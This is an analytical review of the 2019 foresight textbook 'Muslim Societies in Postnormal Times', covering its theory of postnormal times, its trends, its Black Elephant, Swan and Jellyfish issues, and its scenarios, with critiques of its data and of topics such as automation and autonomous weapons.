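# Muslim Societies in Postnormal Times: the 2019 foresight study by Ziauddin Sardar, Jordi Serra and Scott Jordan

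## The book and its theory of postnormal times

*Muslim Societies in Postnormal Times*, by Ziauddin Sardar, Jordi Serra and Scott Jordan, is a textbook about the possible futures of the world's Muslims. The three wrote it for students, academics and policy makers because they could find very little material on Muslim futures to give them. The International Institute of Islamic Thought (IIIT), a research institute and publisher, released it in 2019 with the Centre for Postnormal Policy and Futures Studies, a network of scholars that Sardar directs. Sardar and colleagues issued a revised second edition in 2025.

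The book belongs to an IIIT project called Advancing Education in Muslim Societies. It fits there because IIIT (2018) defines education "in its broadest sense", to include the social and geopolitical conditions around an education system, although IIIT describes the project's research in terms of curriculum, pedagogy, leadership and policy. Sardar, Serra and Jordan also complain that, although history is an essential part of the curriculum, no school or university teaches students about the future, where they will spend the rest of their lives.

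Sardar, Serra and Jordan all work in futures studies, the organised study of how change unfolds and where it might lead. Their book has three parts, each using a different established method. The first examines trends, which are changes that people can already observe over time. The second covers emerging issues, which are early and incomplete signs of change, and sorts them into Black Elephants, Black Swans and Black Jellyfish. The third offers short scenarios, or stories about possible futures, arranged in three "tomorrows". The book aims to build futures literacy, the skill of using imagined futures to understand and guide what one does now.

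Muslim Societies in Postnormal Times is not meant to predict the future. Sardar and colleagues call prediction "a mug's game" for several reasons. There are no facts about the future to work from, and many futures are possible. People who study how a change might unfold may also act differently as a result, and so alter the change itself. Sardar and colleagues also fear that communities which do not imagine their own futures will live in futures that others design for them, chiefly technology companies and billionaires. They call this the colonisation of the future.

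The authors reject the single confident forecast, but not all prediction. They expect current trends to determine most of what happens in the next decade, and Sardar (2015) wrote in *Postnormal Times Revisited* that the theory behind the book "ought to have some predictive element". They also make many conditional claims, of the form "if this continues, expect that", and a reader can fairly hold them to those.

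### Why Muslims in particular should study the future

Sardar, Serra and Jordan also offer Muslim readers a religious argument for working towards a better future. Following the philosopher Ismail al-Faruqi, they treat *tawhid*, the unity of God, as a principle of knowledge, social order and beauty as well as of worship, so anyone who works to increase unity and beauty in the world is already working on a better future. Under *khilafah*, or trusteeship, God has entrusted the earth to human beings, and each generation has to hand it on in good condition. People also shape their *akhirah*, or Hereafter, by what they do on earth, so they are accountable for damaging the prospects of later generations. The authors find the same pattern of effort now and results later in the Qur'an (13:11 and 53:39–41) and in the Prophet's migration from Makkah to Madinah, for which he moved families ahead over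 several months and laid false trails for his pursuers.

All this supports a duty to care how things turn out, but it does not yet show that anyone needs futures studies, because farmers and finance ministries plan ahead without it. To close this gap, Sardar and colleagues draw on al-Ghazali, the eleventh-century theologian, who divided knowledge into two kinds. *Fard ayn* is knowledge that every Muslim must have. *Fard kifaya* is knowledge that some members of a community must acquire, or the whole community suffers. Al-Ghazali's examples of the second kind include medicine, mathematics, agriculture, weaving and tailoring, and he warned that a community without such knowledge "exposes itself to destruction". Sardar and colleagues count futures studies as *fard kifaya* too.

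Sardar, Serra and Jordan make the religious case for futures studies by analogy with medicine, and the analogy is the weak point. In a town without a doctor, people die who could have been saved. It is much harder to identify what a town loses by having no futurist, and by the authors' own account Muslim communities have so far managed almost entirely without the discipline. The argument needs a reason why ordinary foresight used to be enough and no longer is. The theory of postnormal times can supply one, though the authors never spell out the connection. If the theory fails, the religious case supports only a general duty of prudence.

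Sardar, Serra and Jordan mostly avoid the word *ummah*, which Muslims use for their worldwide community. They see it as a moral ideal of how Muslims ought to live with one another, with other communities and with nature. Used as a description, they think, it suggests a single bloc with a single reading of Islam. They quote the Malaysian politician Anwar Ibrahim, who lamented in 1991 that the Muslim world had become insular and had lost the openness that the word properly means.

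*Muslim Societies in Postnormal Times* also objects to the term "Muslim world". It relies on the historian Cemil Aydin's *The Idea of the Muslim World* (2017), which traces the term to the late nineteenth century. Aydin argues that Muslims did not imagine themselves as one global political unit before the 1870s, and that the idea took hold when Orientalist and Islamophobic writing turned "Muslim" into a racial category. Al-Qaida, ISIS and Islamophobes in the West have since found it useful. The term also implies that Muslims live apart from everyone else, which is false of Muslims in Europe and the United States.

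Sardar, Serra and Jordan write "Muslim societies" and "Muslim communities", and keep "the Muslim world" for Muslim-majority countries taken together. But their data are often grouped by country. The population tables, for example, compare "Muslim countries" as a block with the world, because demographers count by country. Many of the book's figures therefore leave out Muslims in places like Birmingham or Chicago, even though its definition of the subject includes them.

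### Three Cs and four Ss

Sardar, Serra and Jordan define postnormal times as an interval between two orders, when people are losing their old certainties, have not yet found replacements for them and can make sense of very little. In normal times, people trust their facts and values and have time to decide. They can isolate a problem, study it and apply a method that has worked before. In postnormal times, problems are tangled together and change faster than anyone can study them. The authors think many things, though not everything, have become postnormal, and more are becoming so.

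Three forces drive the process, and the first is complexity. A simple system has direct causes and effects. A complicated one has more variables, but a patient observer can still understand it. In a complex system, many independent parts interact in many ways. As a result, some uncertainties are hard to treat as calculable risks, and several people can hold different but equally legitimate views of the same situation. Where the parts form a network, the system can also generate positive feedback, a loop in which each effect strengthens its own cause and growth is geometric. A disturbance that grows by half on each pass round the loop is nearly 58 times its original size after ten passes.

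Chaos comes second. Sardar and colleagues say they mean it in the strict sense of chaos theory, in which a tiny difference at the start leads to a colossal difference later. They rightly distinguish this from randomness, but they wrongly describe chaos as the product of a great many variables in a networked system. One variable is enough. The rule *x*ₙ₊₁ = 4*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ), which turns each number between 0 and 1 into the next, is fully deterministic, yet two sequences that begin 0.0001 apart stay close for the first several steps and usually have nothing in common after about fifteen. Similarly, forecasters can usefully predict the weather days ahead but not months ahead. Sardar and colleagues therefore claim too much when they call chaotic systems "neither knowable nor predictable", and this matters in a book about foresight, where how far ahead one can see is a large part of the question.

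They also borrow the idea of an "edge of chaos", a point between stability and breakdown at which a complex system may either collapse or organise itself into a new order. This is a vivid picture of a society in crisis, but it doesn't help a policy maker recognise the edge beforehand or tell which outcome to prepare for.

The last of the three Cs is contradictions. A complex society contains many positions that cannot all be true or all prevail. Sardar, Serra and Jordan argue that no one can resolve such contradictions, only transcend them by building a new position that takes in most of the old ones. Sardar took a more relaxed view in *Welcome to postnormal times* (2010), where he wrote that opposed forces might balance each other, destroy each other or end in a creative transformation, and that people could at least manage them through dialogue. His example was the pace of change, with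 computing power and gene sequencing advancing rapidly while the British class system and African poverty hardly changed.

The three Cs produce change with four features, the four Ss. Speed means that change accelerates. Scope means that it tends to be global, and scale means that it reaches down to the smallest level of life. Simultaneity means that many problems occur at once. As an example of simultaneity, Sardar, in *The Postnormal Times Reader*, cites a 2009 speech in which Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, listed food, fuel, flu and financial crises, all hitting the world at the same time. Scope and scale are harder to tell apart, and in the *Reader* Sardar uses both words for the global reach of events.

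Together, these conditions produce uncertainty. Because everything interacts, nobody can work out the effects of one action in isolation. Small causes can have large effects, so nobody knows which details to watch, and speed forces people to decide before the evidence is in. Uncertainty creates ignorance, and in 2015 Sardar distinguished three kinds. The first is not knowing how complex the world is or how other cultures live. The second concerns questions that only time can answer. In 2009, for example, no one could know how the swine flu virus would mutate. The third and deepest concerns what people cannot or will not think about because their discipline or worldview never leads them to consider it. The rescue of failing car makers, discussed in the 2010 article, is a good example. Governments weighed jobs, emissions and electric engines, but hardly anyone asked what might replace the car.

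### A worked case: water, heat, desert and sea

The book's chapter on environment and liveability is a fair test of its theory. Sardar and colleagues name four pressures on Muslim countries: scarce fresh water, rising temperatures, spreading desert and rising seas. Each makes a place harder to live in, but they argue that the main danger is the combination, which could set up a positive feedback loop and end in catastrophe. Yemeni farmers have deepened their wells by more than 50 metres but get a third of the water they used to. Hotter weather will probably increase energy use. Fast-growing cities put more people in exposed places, and many of these countries already have political and economic troubles. Richer states may buy resources elsewhere or invest in new technology, but poorer ones may be unable to adapt at all.

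Complexity and simultaneity are easy to see here, but Sardar, Serra and Jordan assert a feedback loop without tracing one. Four pressures can add up without forming a loop. A real loop would be that hotter summers lead to more air conditioning, which burns more fuel and warms the climate further. This loop is slow and global, and no single Muslim country controls it, but it does contain a real contradiction between keeping people alive in the heat and cutting emissions. Speed fits the case poorly, because water tables fall over decades and the decline is easy to observe. The chapter's most dramatic image, a map of the Middle East after a seven-metre rise in sea level, shows which coasts are low but gives little information about the coming decades. Sardar, Serra and Jordan themselves call sea-level projections speculative, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in its 2021 assessment,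 put the likely rise by 2100 at roughly a metre or less.

### Where the theory came from, and the quarrel over "normal"

Sardar launched the theory in the 2010 article, which he wrote at the end of his long editorship of the journal *Futures*. The word "postnormal" came from the philosopher Jerome Ravetz and the mathematician Silvio Funtowicz, who had published a paper on "post-normal science" there in 1993. They had in mind policy questions on which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". Laboratory science cannot settle such questions in time, they argued, so everyone with a legitimate stake, not only scientists, has to help judge the evidence. In the 1980s and 1990s, for example, British advisers on mad cow disease had to weigh the cost of mass slaughter against a small but conceivable chance that the disease would spread to humans, years before anyone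 knew whether it would. By February 2009, Sardar notes, the human form had killed 164 people in Britain.

Sardar applied this account of science to society as a whole. The two theories share vocabulary, but Funtowicz and Ravetz had described a type of problem that can arise in any century, while Sardar described a historical period. His theory therefore implies that there was once a normal time and that it is ending.

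Rakesh Kapoor attacked this claim in *Futures* in 2011. He makes two points in his abstract, which appears in NUSAP's *Special Issue on Post Normal Science, Futures, March 2011* (2011). The first is that "postnormal" captures the gloom of a West shaken by terrorism, recession and climate change, but that India and most of Asia were confident and needed more of the modernisation and efficiency that Sardar had declared obsolete. The second is that the normality of the twentieth-century West was an illusion, which lasted only as long as people ignored what industrial growth was doing to health and the environment. The strongest objection to the theory extends this second point slightly, to say that times were never normal for most of humanity.

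The 2010 article is open to the charge. In its normal world the economy grows steadily, people can rely on medicine, and they live in safe, cohesive communities. This fairly describes a comfortable part of Britain and few other places. In the 2015 reply, Sardar redefined "normal" as the dominant way of being, doing and knowing, upheld by convention and institutions. The word did not imply approval, since it covered racism, misogyny, polluting industry and the marginalisation of huge numbers of people. Sardar also denied that the theory is Western, arguing that no country can opt out of financial shocks or a changing climate. But he conceded that modernity had barely touched large parts of rural India, Africa and South America, and that a place without dense networks and feedback has not become postnormal, though it could.

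The new definition answers Kapoor's charge that the theory mourns a golden age, because a dominant order can lose control even if it never served most people. But it still counts as normal whatever "we are able to predict and control", and a landless labourer in Bihar or a refugee from Iraq could never predict or control much. Sardar (2025) moves closer to the critics in *Afterthoughts*, granting that the world before COVID-19 was already abnormal for refugees, for victims of climate change and for people interned because of their faith. Mayo (2026), in *An Introduction to Postnormal Times Theory*, describes the old norms as precarious and "often exclusionary". This later version is more useful for a book about Muslim societies, since many of its readers knew the old order mainly as people subjected to it.

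Among other critics, Sam Cole suspected that the three Cs owed more to alliteration than to evidence, and Jay Gary called the theory embryonic and offered a model of change from ecology to fill it out. Sardar accepted that the theory needed a more robust framework. He answered Cole by pointing to evidence, mostly a long list of striking events. One of the better examples is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms drove the Dow Jones index down by almost 1,000 points within minutes before it recovered. The crash involved feedback, speed and a dense network. But American regulators responded with automatic trading halts for individual shares, the sort of control that Sardar says no longer works.

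In the introduction to their trends, Sardar and colleagues call it "self-evident" that uncertainty is increasing, but they concede that no one is tracking it and no numbers are available. Without a measure of uncertainty over time, striking events cannot show that the world as a whole has become more uncertain than it was in, say, 1914 or 1942.

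## How the study sorts trends and emerging issues

Sardar and colleagues want each trend measured within a particular context, because opposite trends can occur at the same time. For example, the populations of Europe and East Asia are ageing, while a third of Pakistanis are under 15.

According to Sardar, Serra and Jordan, most trends follow an S-curve, in which change begins slowly, takes off, and levels out when it meets a structural limit. The standard equation for such a curve is d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *r* is the early rate of growth and *K* is the ceiling. Growth is nearly exponential while *x* is small and slows toward zero as *x* approaches *K*.

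Early data reveal very little about the ceiling on a trend's growth. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and at first grow by about 10 per cent a year, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After ten years they are at 2.67 and 2.71, a difference few surveys could detect. After sixty years they are at 80 and 288. This is a good reason to accept the book's caveat that "trends are not destiny". The book's own reasons are that people can redirect a trend and that unexpected developments can break it.

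The 19 trends cover population, environment, polluted cities, migration, governance, the economy, science, war, cyberattacks, education, health, gender inequality, religion and culture, entertainment and sport, Islamophobia, social media and AI, Islamic thought, uncertainty, and anxiety. Several of the chapters on these trends don't measure a change. The one on religion and culture relies mainly on a single round of opinion polls, in which 96 per cent of Egyptian Muslims but only 37 per cent of Albanian Muslims said Islam is the only way to heaven. One round of polls can't show whether either figure is rising or falling. The science chapter is slightly better because it gives two years of data on research spending, which rose in Muslim countries from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of GDP between 2011 and 2012, against a world figure of about 2.2 per cent.

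Some of the study's data needs checking, and the authors tell readers to examine it critically. They expect cities such as Cairo and Kuala Lumpur to have average summer temperatures of 74 to 77°C in the sunniest hours by 2100. No weather station has ever recorded an air temperature above 57°C, so these figures are probably a heat index, which adds the effect of humidity.

Nobody tracks the growth of uncertainty, and the study's only evidence for it is an Amazon search that returned at least 7,000 titles containing the word, which at best measures publishing. The chapter on Islamic thought has no statistics either, but its evidence is much better because it includes changes in the law, which anyone can look up and date. Morocco's new family code, for example, raised the minimum age of marriage for women from 15 to 18 and let them marry without a guardian's legal approval.

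### Population, the best-measured trend

Sardar and colleagues put the world's Muslim population at 1.1 billion in 1990 and 1.62 billion in 2010. They cite projections of 2.19 billion in 2030, or 26.4 per cent of humanity, and 2.76 billion in 2050. Muslim countries have higher fertility than the world average, and a larger share of their people are of childbearing age. Their infant mortality also fell from 70 deaths per 1,000 births in 1990 to 40 in 2010.

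The 2030 projection assumes average growth of 1.5 per cent a year, which would take the number of Muslims from 1.62 billion in 2010 to about 2.18 billion in 2030 (1.62 × 1.015²⁰ ≈ 2.18). At that rate, there would have been roughly 1.88 billion Muslims in 2020, but Pew Research Center's *Islam was the world’s fastest-growing religion from 2010 to 2020* (2025) gives 2.0 billion, an increase of 347 million in ten years.

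Part of the gap comes from a revised starting point, since Pew now puts the 2010 figure at 1.7 billion (India TV, 2025). Growth was also faster than the book assumed, at 21 per cent over the decade, or about 1.9 per cent a year. The book's figure of 2.19 billion for 2030 is probably too low, because it would require growth of just 0.9 per cent a year from 2020, less than half the recent rate. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Muslims already make up 25.6 per cent of the world's population. It attributes the growth to youth and high birth rates, as the book does, and not to conversion.

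For Europe, by contrast, the book overestimates Muslim growth, expecting Muslims to become "the major religious groups" in several countries. Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025), in *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*, found that the Muslim share did not rise by as much as five percentage points in any European country. It rose by four points in Sweden, three in Austria and one in Germany, partly because of refugees from Syria. In the book's own migration chapter, the highest projected Muslim share in Europe in 2050 is Sweden's, at 20.5 per cent, far below a majority. The careless wording matters because the far right exploits fear of a Muslim majority, as Sardar, Serra and Jordan themselves point out.

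### Emerging issues and the three animals

Futurists also call an emerging issue a weak signal, because the evidence for it is still thin. Sardar and colleagues say that every trend began as one, though many emerging issues come to nothing or go dormant for years, as electric cars did before the 2010s. They cite the American futurist Jim Dator's point that trends seldom continue and that emerging issues are among the things that can stop them. Finding such issues takes intuition and imagination, but Sardar and colleagues still require some documentation, however slight. They want the analyst to ask for whom the issue is emerging, because something new in one country may be routine in another.

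The authors call their three animals the menagerie of postnormal potentialities, and intend each to expose a different bias in the observer.

A Black Elephant is a likely, high-impact event that people overlook or choose to ignore. The bias behind this is a preference for one outcome that persists despite contrary evidence. The study's examples are the 2008 financial crisis, Brexit and the election of Donald Trump, all of which many people dismissed beforehand. Calling these events likely relies partly on hindsight, since an event can be foolish to dismiss without being likely. British polls before the referendum were close, and some well-known American forecasters gave Trump less than one chance in three.

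One of the book's nine Black Elephants is the breakdown of the European Union. The authors say that none of the parties pushing for reform wants a break-up, but if they keep threatening one to get their way, they could lose control of it. By late 2026, Britain was still the only member state to have left. That doesn't refute the chapter, but nobody can check its claim that a break-up is "likely" without a number or a date.

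The chapter on Muslim women's independence fits the label better. The authors report that women are qualifying as religious scholars and imams, and they describe a campaign in Tunisia that began with a complaint of sexual harassment at work. Outsiders who expect to see only oppressed women can easily miss these changes. Such progress can be reversed, as it was in Afghanistan, where the Taliban closed secondary schools to girls after 2021.

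The idea of the Black Swan comes from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb. Europeans had only seen white swans and assumed all swans were white, until they came across black ones in Australia in the seventeenth century. A Black Swan is an event outside past experience that nobody anticipates. The bias is to treat a pattern in one's experience as a law. Since there is often nothing to see in advance, Sardar and colleagues suggest looking for gaps, glitches and data that don't fit, and asking people what they think could never happen and why.

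Sardar, Serra and Jordan include nuclear fusion and asteroid mining among their eight Black Swans. Cheap fusion would quickly replace oil and hit the producing countries hard, so they propose that Muslim countries form a coalition to develop their own. Asteroid mining could bring water and metals to rich states and reduce demand for what poorer countries mine and export. The chapter values one asteroid at more than 100 trillion dollars, but that estimate came from a company that hoped to mine asteroids, and it doesn't account for how so much metal would affect the price.

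A Black Jellyfish is a small, familiar thing that people wrongly dismiss as unimportant. It can grow suddenly through positive feedback, as jellyfish do when they multiply into a bloom, and cause disorder. In a smart home, for example, a voice assistant that orders groceries seems trivial, but it records the household's habits and uses them to make better suggestions, so people use it more and it collects more data. Sardar, Serra and Jordan worry that autocrats could use such records to control people, and that police could use them for racial profiling.

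Gene editing is another. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, has made the work cheap enough for modest laboratories. Sardar, Serra and Jordan warn that uneven laws leave room for ambitious researchers, most notably in China. Their warning had already come true nearly a year before the book came out, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited.

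### Artificial intelligence and robots

AI appears in the book as both a trend and a Black Elephant. The trend chapter begins with Sophia, a talking robot from Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong, to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship in October 2017. A false story that the kingdom had beheaded the robot then spread on social media. Sardar and colleagues take the episode to show two technologies working together, one that produces humanlike machines and another that spreads whatever people will share about them.

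The main economic warning is that unemployment in Muslim countries will rise "quite drastically", which the authors "safely assume" from two forecasts. One is a projected net loss of 7.1 million jobs in the West between 2015 and 2020; the World Economic Forum's 2016 report on the future of jobs is among their listed sources. The other, from the International Labour Organisation, is that world unemployment would rise by 11 million by 2020. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't support that conclusion. The United States and the European Union alone had a workforce of about 400 million, so the projected Western loss is less than 2 per cent of it, and a loss in the West doesn't by itself imply a loss in Egypt or Indonesia.

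The Black Elephant chapter, "The Robots are Coming!", explains how automation could threaten jobs in poorer countries. Many companies manufacture there because labour is cheap. If machines can do the work for less, that advantage disappears, and workers need higher skills to stay employed. This would be very serious for Bangladesh, which earns most of its export income from clothing. However, the chapter predicts that maintenance and other new work will make up for some of the early job losses. It says mass unemployment will not come until robots can repair and build themselves.

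So far, factories have not moved back to rich countries in the way the argument implies. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, then announced in 2019 that it would close both and use the technology at its suppliers in Asia. Meanwhile, AI has advanced fastest in writing, coding and other desk work. In the trend chapter, the authors did expect white-collar workers to suffer too, but robots feature heavily in the book's picture of the future, and a freelance programmer in Lahore may now be at greater risk than a machinist in Dhaka. The authors' advice to reform education still holds, though it is harder to say what to teach when skilled jobs are also exposed.

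Lethal autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without human intervention, and more than 40 countries had begun research on automating warfare. Such weapons could be cheap, and a government that loses no soldiers doesn't have to write to bereaved families, so going to war becomes easier. Because the West's war on terror was still going on, Sardar, Serra and Jordan expected these weapons to be used first in Muslim-majority countries and most of the victims to be Muslims.

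The first half of that may well have come true, though with different people in charge. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces allied with Libya's recognised government had used drones to hunt retreating fighters in 2020. The panel named the Kargu-2, a Turkish model that can attack without a link to its operator, but did not establish that the drone had picked its own targets. If it had, the first known victims of such an attack were in a Muslim-majority country, but so were the people who used the weapon, and a company in Turkey, also a Muslim-majority country, had made it.

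The prediction about who most of the victims would be looks less certain. Since 2022 the biggest testing ground has been Ukraine, where both armies use AI to guide some drones on the last stretch to a target after jamming cuts the radio link. Gaza fits the authors' fear more closely. Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinian men as suspected militants, and that officers often spent only seconds checking each name. The army disputed this account. Lavender isn't an autonomous weapon, since people still ordered the strikes, but checking a name for a few seconds adds very little human judgement.

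Sardar and colleagues also expect bots, programs that pose as people online, to spread Islamophobia, undermine social movements in Muslim countries and recruit for extremists. Fake accounts were already driving anti-Muslim abuse by 2017, according to an article in *The Observer* on the study's reading list. Sardar and colleagues suggest that Muslims could use bots themselves to expose wrongdoing and fight hostile bots.

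Sardar, Serra and Jordan return to Sophia when they ask whether robots should have rights. They also ask whether the world should settle human rights before it discusses rights for machines. Saudi women still lived under male guardianship when the robot got its citizenship, and many refugees have no citizenship at all. Their question is fair, but the Saudi case is weak evidence that robots are gaining rights, because the announcement came at an investment conference and its legal effect was never clear.

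Code can be a weapon even without a robot. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, by attacking the machines that controlled them, whereas earlier attacks had mostly stolen information. The authors overstate its effect when they say it could "halt Iran's nuclear program", because Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. They are more convincing when they warn that each newly automated hospital or factory gives attackers another target, and that future attackers may alter data instead of stealing it.

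The book also describes two smaller cases. In 2016 thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and took 81 million dollars. They might have taken close to a billion if they had not misspelled "foundation". In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by sending users to a dummy page, but the false route accidentally spread abroad. It affected two-thirds of the world's internet users, by the authors' count, and crashed the company's own servers. Training more engineers, which the book recommends, would help against both break-ins and accidents.

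### Do the labels fit?

The book lists a war between the United States and China and nuclear fusion as Black Swans, but neither fits the definition of something nobody anticipates. Military planners in both countries prepare for such a war. The chapter itself mentions war games, and its sources include *War with China*, a 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. The chapter also reports a budget of 6.6 billion euros for ITER, a single international fusion project.

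A third Black Swan, "Apps for Crime", describes criminals who use AI to fake a child's voice and image and demand a ransom from the parents. This was one of the book's better warnings, and by 2023 American regulators were alerting families to scams that used cloned voices. But somebody had already anticipated criminal use of AI, as the chapter's sources include a 2018 *Wired* article headlined "It's only a matter of time before criminals turn AIs against us".

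Sardar, Serra and Jordan say that the labels are "a product of our discernment", that readers may see things differently, and that they placed each issue where they thought it mattered most for Muslims. This defence is candid and has some merit. Aboriginal Australians had always known about black swans, so only Europeans were surprised by them. A war over Taiwan could likewise be a Black Swan for a finance ministry in Jakarta that had never considered it, however many studies RAND had published.

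But the defence works only if each entry identifies the people who are failing to see, and few entries do. "The Robots are Coming!" is one example. The general public was not ignoring robots, since few technologies had received more attention by 2019, from Stephen Hawking's warnings to Hollywood films. Muslim governments may have been, though the United Arab Emirates had appointed a minister for AI in 2017. The authors may have meant religious scholars, since they call for urgent attention from "Muslim scholars and thinkers". The remedy depends on which group is meant, and readers can't tell that from the label alone.

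Sardar and colleagues think there is slightly less evidence for Black Jellyfish than for Black Swans. This is odd, because a Black Jellyfish is an ordinary thing that people believe they already understand, such as capitalism, the book's first example. There should be plenty of evidence that it exists, but an analyst still has to find the feedback that could make it grow and a reason to think that people have dismissed it as too small to matter.

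## The Three Tomorrows and the 25 scenarios

The third part of the book builds scenarios on these trends and emerging issues. Scenario writers normally use the present tense, as if the events had already happened, and write several so that readers don't mistake any one for a forecast. Sardar and colleagues wrote 25, most about a page or less, and sorted them into three "tomorrows".

The Three Tomorrows scheme appeared before the book, in *The Three Tomorrows of Postnormal Times* (Sardar and Sweeney, 2016), which divides the future partly by how far away it is and partly by where people's ideas about it come from.

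The Extended Present is the near future that today's deeply embedded trends will shape. In 2014, for example, the editor of a gadget magazine boasted of having predicted Apple's "iWatch" four years earlier. Wearable computers were already an established trend, so the product wasn't hard to foresee, but the name was wrong because another firm had registered it in 2008. Forecasts for the Extended Present often get the direction right and the details wrong.

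Familiar Futures are futures that people already picture from films, science fiction, advertising and corporate visions. Sardar and Sweeney mention the robots of *Star Wars* and the cityscapes of *Blade Runner*. They think such images help produce what they show, and they count Mecca among the cities that Disneyland has inspired.

Unthought Futures are futures that people leave out because they contradict the assumptions of their worldview. Sardar and colleagues stress that these futures are not unthinkable. They compare leaving them out to colour blindness, in which a person sees two tints but can't tell them apart.

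| Tomorrow | Rough time span | Main uncertainty | Animal | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Present | Next 5 to 10 years | How large a known change will be | Black Elephant | 10 |
| Familiar Futures | 10 to 20 years | Which way change will go | Black Swan | 10 |
| Unthought Futures | Beyond 20 years | Whether one's worldview can make sense of the change at all | Black Jellyfish | 5 |

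The time spans are loose, and the three tomorrows can unfold together. Sardar and Sweeney recall a publicist for whom an unthought future arrived within a day. In December 2013, just before flying from London to Cape Town, she posted a joke about AIDS to her 170 Twitter followers. When she landed eleven hours later, it was the top trending topic worldwide, and she lost her job.

Two of the pairings with animals make sense. The Black Elephant fits the Extended Present because people can already see the evidence for it. The Black Jellyfish fits the Unthought Futures because it starts as something ordinary and can grow until nobody's worldview accounts for it. Pairing the Black Swan with the Familiar Futures does not make sense, because nobody anticipates a Black Swan and people have seen Familiar Futures many times in films. Asteroid mining, for example, is one of the book's Black Swans, but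 it also appears among the Familiar Futures as "Mining Community", in which a Muslim crew brings home an asteroid worth 1.7 trillion dollars.

### The Manufactured Normalcy Field

The theory also borrows the Manufactured Normalcy Field, which Venkatesh Rao introduced in Ribbonfarm's *welcome to the future nauseous* (2012), to explain why people overlook change happening in front of them. The field is the familiar sense of an unchanging present, which people and designers maintain by fitting new things into old categories. Airline passengers travel at 500 miles an hour, but the airline keeps climbs and turns so gentle that they feel nothing their ancestors couldn't have felt on a fast boat. A smartphone is a handheld computer, but people adopted it as a kind of telephone.

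Sardar and colleagues made the idea more political. In their version, powerful institutions, the media, markets, ideology and religion all help shape what counts as normal. This is useful because an airline hides speed to keep passengers calm, while a government may call a crisis normal to avoid acting on it. But they go too far in saying that the field largely "drives the dominant trends of our time", since carbon dioxide warms the planet whatever people regard as normal. The field is better at explaining why societies react so slowly.

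### Questions in place of a matrix

Futurists often write scenarios with a 2x2 matrix. They pick two independent factors that are both important and uncertain, then combine a high and a low value of each to get four scenarios, normally a best case, a worst case and two in between. For Muslim societies, the factors might be how hot the climate becomes and how well Muslim states cooperate. The matrix is clear and easy to teach, but it only varies factors that futurists already consider important.

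Sardar and colleagues use a set of questions for each tomorrow. For the Extended Present, they ask where current trends logically lead, whether the results will add to complexity, chaos or contradictions, and what new element might appear. For Familiar Futures, they ask how emerging issues might develop, how the failures of the Extended Present might bring about the next stage, and which futures are more probable and which preferable. For Unthought Futures, they ask which options people have left out, how worldviews limit what people can see, and "What must be unlearned?"

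Jordi Serra, one of the book's three authors, later criticised the scheme in *Building Scenarios With the Three Tomorrows* (Serra del Pino, 2021). He argued that it is an approach rather than a method, because the 2016 paper never explains how to build a scenario. The article supplies the missing steps and shows how a researcher can use the matrix, crossing the two most influential trends to explore the Extended Present or the two most uncertain ones to explore Familiar Futures. It also uses all three animals together to check for bias, which avoids the awkward match between Black Swans and familiar images.

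Like the 2016 paper, the book gives the questions and the finished stories for most scenarios but leaves out the answers in between, so a student can't see how one led to the other. This omission matters more because Sardar and colleagues say good scenarios come from many minds and that groups usually write them in workshops, but they report no workshop for their own 25. Serra del Pino tested the approach for more than four years with students, scholars and professionals, and World Futures Review's *Postnormal Matters* (2021) mentions workshops in various locations. This suggests that people can use the approach, but it isn't evidence for these stories.

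The scenarios have no likelihoods or calendar years, although a few contain clues to their dates. In "China's Muslim Leap Forward", Beijing brings in Muslim workers to staff its factories, and the president announces the plan at the 24th congress of the Chinese Communist Party. The party meets every five years and held its 19th congress in 2017, so the 24th should fall in 2042. That is more than twenty years after the book appeared, and far too late to fit the book's definition of the Extended Present.

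### From gang violence to shared theology

Most of the Extended Present scenarios are grim. In "Desolate Panorama", robots and AI take over shops, factories and finance, unemployment soars and welfare runs out. Far-right movements in the United States and Europe blame immigrants. Bots fill online forums with fake news and faked video, until they conduct most of the political argument. Muslim families can't get citizenship or decent work, and many young men join gangs. The earlier doubts about the book's job forecasts apply here too, but the scenario adds to the trend chapters by showing a real feedback loop, in which propaganda portrays Muslims as dangerous, voters shut them out, and some of the excluded then behave as portrayed.

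"Hamam Wars" contains another loop. A computer worm blacks out Riyadh for weeks, hospital patients die and the desalination plants stop. Nobody knows whether it came from the Iranian army, an angry Qatari, Russian criminals or a teenager in Macedonia. The Saudis blame Iran and retaliate with a new version of Stuxnet, which causes a nuclear meltdown. Iran blocks the Strait of Hormuz, the United States and NATO join the Saudi side, and ten years later soldiers are still fighting in heat that one commander compares to a *hamam*, or steam bath. The account of how a cyberattack could start a war is convincing because the Saudi government has to decide whom to punish before anyone can establish who did it.

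"Smart Youth" is more hopeful. Young Muslims build an online network of almost half a billion people and use it against a media tycoon who controls news and internet access in several countries. After nine days of boycotts, strikes and protests, the board agrees to split the company into 17 parts. However, at the start of the story, 82 per cent of people in Muslim societies are 25 or younger. Even in Niger, one of the youngest countries in the world, the figure is only about 70 per cent. The scenario is meant to extend present trends, so it shouldn't depend on a population younger than any that exists.

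Among the Familiar Futures, "Unattainable Madinah" and "An Inexhaustible Spring" both begin with an attack with dirty bombs on Islam's holy cities. In the first, the hajj becomes impossible, each sect blames the others for bringing down God's punishment, and Muslim states collapse one after another. In the second, Muslims unite. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation succeeds after a long history of failure, Sunnis and Shias develop a shared theology, and pilgrims perform the hajj in virtual reality until they can rebuild.

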